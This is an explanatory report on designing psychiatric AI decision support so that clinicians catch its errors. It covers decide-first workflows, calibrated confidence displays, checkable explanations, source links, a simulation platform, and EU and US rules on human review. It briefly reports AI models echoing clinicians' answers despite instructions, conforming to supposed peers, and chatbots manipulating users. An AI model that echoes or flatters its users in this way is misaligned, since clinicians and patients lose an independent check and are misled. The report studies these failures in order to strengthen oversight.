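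The veterinary radiologists who decided first took about as long on average as those who didn't, roughly 190 seconds per image, but the times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Those who decided first rated the AI as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. That last effect could be a serious drawback in psychiatry, where a colleague's view is one of the few ways to settle a doubtful diagnosis.

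A randomised trial found no significant overall difference in scores between doctors who saw an AI's analysis first and doctors who worked alone first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The second group scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

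This result is to be expected with a strong AI. It scored close to 90% on its own, so doctors who let it influence them usually did better. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show how well either order protects against a convincing mistake.

It did reveal an unexpected problem with having doctors decide first. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had instructions to disregard them. As with the model that conformed to its supposed peers, the second opinion was no longer independent. The simplest solution is to generate the AI's report without the clinician's answer and hide the report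 until she has recorded her answer.

In a variant of this design, the AI gives its opinion only if it differs from the user's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants kept their answer 84% of the time when the AI contradicted a correct answer, and 41% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one. They were therefore much better than the laryngology clinicians at telling good advice from bad, but they did not perform significantly differently overall from people who saw all the advice. The design would spare a busy psychiatrist from reading reports that agree with her. But she would still know that the AI agreed when it gave no opinion, and this could reassure her when both were wrong.

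The closest evidence to psychiatry is an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Software can require a psychiatrist to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's report, but she may type "depression" without much thought, just to unlock it.

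Patients may prefer doctors to form an independent view before looking at AI output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants trusted doctors less when they used AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctors had formed their own view first. The order had less effect on whether participants would follow the doctor's advice.

In psychiatry, asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's diagnosis also requires choosing which parts of its report to hide. If an AI interviewer has already questioned the patient, its summary will influence the psychiatrist even when the suggested diagnosis is hidden. She could see the patient and write down her own diagnosis before reading either, but then the software would save her little time in the interview. Hiding only the diagnosis would save more time but protect her judgement less.

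### Showing how uncertain the AI is

An uncertainty display is meant to direct a clinician's attention to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. It could reduce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which a general warning about AI cannot do.

The displayed probabilities have to be accurate to be useful. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of patients given a 70% chance of depression have it. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) show that calibration can differ widely between conditions within one system. For depression, an adjustment reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 12.8 percentage points to 2.8. For PTSD, the average gap was still 17.1 points after adjustment, and it reached 68 points in the worst part of the range. The interviews included too few people with PTSD for good calibration. A psychologist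 who had learned to trust the depression figure would have no reason to doubt the PTSD figure shown beside it.

Clinicians also have to respond to the AI's confidence figure, and the veterinary experiment suggests that a simple flag can influence them more than the figure does. The display gave the AI's confidence in every finding and added a red triangle if it was 60% or more. When radiologists saw the AI's output with the image, they reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those with a confidence of 60% to 65%, which had triangles. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

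Any display that divides a scale into categories, including the traffic light in the nudge trial and the 2% threshold for VSAIL's suicide-risk alerts, may make similar patients look different. A patient just below a threshold has almost the same risk as one just above it, but only one is flagged. Removing the flag would avoid this, though a column of unmarked percentages is easier to ignore. Canvas Dx instead gives no answer in uncertain cases, which leaves more of the work to the clinician.

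Even a well-calibrated confidence figure reflects only the information given to the software. If nobody asked the 34-year-old man about mania, an AI could give a 90% probability of depression and be correct for 90% of patients with the same recorded answers. His psychiatrist could not tell from the figure that one more question could change it.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because people do not use them to check the AI's answer. The antidepressant experiment showed that a list of true facts about a patient can make a bad recommendation look well founded. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch.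 *AI Watchdog* reports that five studies with 731 participants found this pattern.

A rough calculation shows why clinicians might reasonably skip a check. Suppose a psychiatrist would spend an hour to avoid a particular mistake, and the AI makes it in one report out of 20. If a check always catches the mistake, it is worth up to three minutes of her time per report. She should make a two-minute check and skip a ten-minute one. If the AI improves and makes the mistake in only one report out of 100, even the two-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. A better AI therefore gives clinicians less reason to look for its remaining errors, unless checking becomes quicker too.

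An explanation helps most when it gives the clinician something definite to verify. The statement "He reports six weeks of low mood and no previous period of elevated mood" contains two claims she can check by asking the patient, while "This patient's history suggests a mood disorder" is too vague to check in this way. The claim about elevated mood would also prompt her to ask about specific earlier periods, such as last spring.

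*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) offers some evidence from medicine that letting clinicians inspect a model's steps may help them judge its output. One of the models it tested used tools, such as searches or calculations, and physicians could see the steps. Physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones with every model, but both errors were more common with a reasoning model that worked without tools (27.4% for over-reliance and 52.9% for rejection of correct output). The physicians were ranking outputs by how willing they would be to rely on them, not treating patients. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the visible steps caused the improvement.

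Detailed explanations take time to read, and a language model can write a convincing one for a wrong answer. An explanation is a safeguard only to the extent that the clinician can check its claims against something the model did not write.

### Linking each statement to its source

If every statement in a psychiatric report links to the part of the interview recording or transcript it came from, a psychiatrist can verify it in seconds instead of searching through an hour of conversation. The KAIST dashboard links statements this way. SimClinician has a panel of timestamped quotations from the patient, grouped under headings such as avoidance and negative statements about oneself. Its designers intend the panel to help psychologists look for evidence against the AI's estimate.

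Linking an AI's statements to the patient data behind them could help doctors spot errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. The case described him as feeling feverish, but his measured temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual definition of a fever. One doctor noticed and corrected the AI. If the word "fever" had linked to the temperature reading, any doctor who clicked on it could have seen the problem.

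None of the studies covered here measured how many more errors clinicians catch with such links. The case for them rests on evidence that people check more when checking is easy, and on the kinds of error found in drafted notes. To test the links, researchers could insert false statements into interview summaries and leave out relevant information, give half the clinicians working links, and record which errors the clinicians corrected and which links they opened.

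Links do little to reveal omissions, but a display could also mark the transcript passages that the summary doesn't use. If the summary of the 34-year-old man left out his spending spree, his remarks about it would be marked. The psychiatrist would still have to read the marked passages, which would include most of an ordinary conversation.

A link can also create false confidence. A clinician may assume that a linked statement is correct and not open the link, or the linked passage may mention the right topic without supporting the claim. Quotations pose a similar risk if the software that estimated severe depression also selects them, because it may select those that support its estimate. If recordings are kept for clinicians to check, patients may speak less freely and the service must protect more sensitive material.

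### Testing designs with simulated psychologists

Cenacchi and colleagues built SimClinician to let researchers try out designs before recruiting psychologists. It uses 276 recorded clinical interviews from the E-DAIC research collection. The dashboard shows questionnaire scores, features of the patient's voice and the transcript, and an animated face copies the patient's expressions and gaze without revealing the patient's identity. The AI estimates the severity of depression and PTSD, and the psychologist can then accept the estimate, raise it, lower it or defer the decision.

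In the published tests so far, software has made all the decisions in place of psychologists, following rules that Cenacchi and colleagues wrote. One set of rules made the software more likely to raise the AI's estimate, another to lower it, and a third to seek more information. The researchers combined these sets with different displays, explanations, time limits and confirmation steps to create 48 conditions, and ran 10,000 simulated cases in each.

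In the main result, a confirmation step that applied only when a simulated psychologist wanted to override the AI raised acceptance of the AI's estimate by 22.9 percentage points. This rise was at least partly built in, because the published algorithm changes an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability falls below a set level. Because the simulation depends on that rule, it can't show whether real psychologists would behave in the same way.

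The rise in acceptance would not necessarily be an improvement either. Cenacchi and colleagues describe the confirmation step as a guardrail, but they do not report whether the accepted estimates were correct. Making overrides take more effort discourages disagreement, which helps when the AI is right but worsens over-reliance when it is wrong. Cognitive forcing usually adds the effort to accepting instead, by making people think first. A useful experiment would compare confirmation steps for overrides only, acceptances only, both and neither.

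The timing results have a similar limitation. The software made 95% of its decisions within about 139 milliseconds, which shows that the interface responds quickly, but a person would need longer than that to read a single sentence. The calibration figures given earlier do not depend on how the simulated psychologists behave, because they describe the AI's predictions. However, they are less solid than the 338,123 cases behind them suggest, because those cases reuse the same interviews. The researchers set aside 70% of participants for this test, so the figures rest on roughly 190 people.

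The platform does offer a working interface that records every decision along with the evidence on display. Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated clinicians lack the richness of real reasoning and propose small pilot studies with clinicians as the next step. In these pilots, researchers could use the measures from the first section to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately for each design, including the timestamped quotations.

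### What the law requires of a reviewer

Legislators have mostly relied on a human reviewer to catch the AI's errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

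These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Software that suggests a psychiatric diagnosis would usually belong in that group, while an AI scribe that only drafts notes might not count as high-risk.

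Requiring awareness of automation bias offers limited protection, since wrong recommendations misled even the trained doctors in the first Pakistani trial. The duty to design for effective oversight could achieve more if regulators interpreted it as requiring evidence, such as a test of how many planted errors clinicians catch when using the product's actual interface.

Since 2016, US federal law has excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from its definition of a medical device, which exempts the software from FDA regulation. One condition is that the software must let professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Nobody has to show that clinicians carry out this review.

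The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gives one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a regulated device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Psychiatry often offers more than one reasonable option, so the change may matter less there. Where it does apply, the clinician loses a list that might have prompted her to compare alternatives.

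Illinois has a more direct rule in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may not produce therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The act covers psychologists, social workers and other therapists, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians and therefore psychiatrists. The act also doesn't specify what a review must involve, so a psychologist who read a plan for ten seconds without comparing it with the session notes could still say they had reviewed and approved it.

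### What a signature can and cannot show

A clinician's signature is still worth requiring, because it gives the patient a named person who can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it. A clinician can also get information the software didn't have, by asking the patient another question or telephoning a relative. Clinicians who know they will be held responsible have a reason to read the report carefully. Without a signature, a hospital and a software company could each blame the other for a wrong diagnosis.

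A clinician can sign a report without checking it. Van Zyl warns that automation bias inappropriately transfers responsibility from the psychologist's judgement to the system. A signature may hide that transfer, because the record looks the same whether the psychologist or the software made the decision. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a review which found that automation bias is especially strong when an interface encourages acceptance by default and requires no justification. A draft report with a "sign" button at the bottom is one such interface.

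The clinician's sense of having checked is not much better evidence. The same article describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases, so a clinician could sign a wrong report in good faith.

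A stronger objection is that review may make decisions worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in JAMA, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, partly because clinicians are unreliable judges of when to trust a model. The antidepressant experiment is consistent with this, since its simulated system would have scored far higher alone than the clinicians did with its help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using AI did no better than the AI alone.

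That objection is weaker in psychiatric practice than in written cases. A vignette contains all the relevant facts, but a psychiatrist often has to discover them, and she may be the only one who can notice that the patient's manner contradicts his answers. The reference standard is also too uncertain to show that an AI diagnoses real psychiatric patients better than clinicians do. Even if an AI were shown to be better, accuracy would be only part of the case for a clinician's signature, because the patient would still need someone to answer for the decision.

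Services could ask for better evidence of review than a signature. If reports had as many errors as the Berlin ones and clinicians signed them without making a single edit, a manager could be fairly sure that nobody had checked them. Software can also record whether a clinician opened the linked passages, though people may click on links without reading them once they know their clicks are recorded. Audits avoid that problem by comparing a random sample of signed reports with the recordings, but they take staff time and reduce patients' privacy.

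For an important diagnosis, the most useful evidence may be a short note of what the clinician checked outside the report. If the 34-year-old man's psychiatrist recorded that she had asked him and a relative about periods of elevated mood, along with their answers, a colleague could see how she had tested the diagnosis of depression and where she might have gone wrong.
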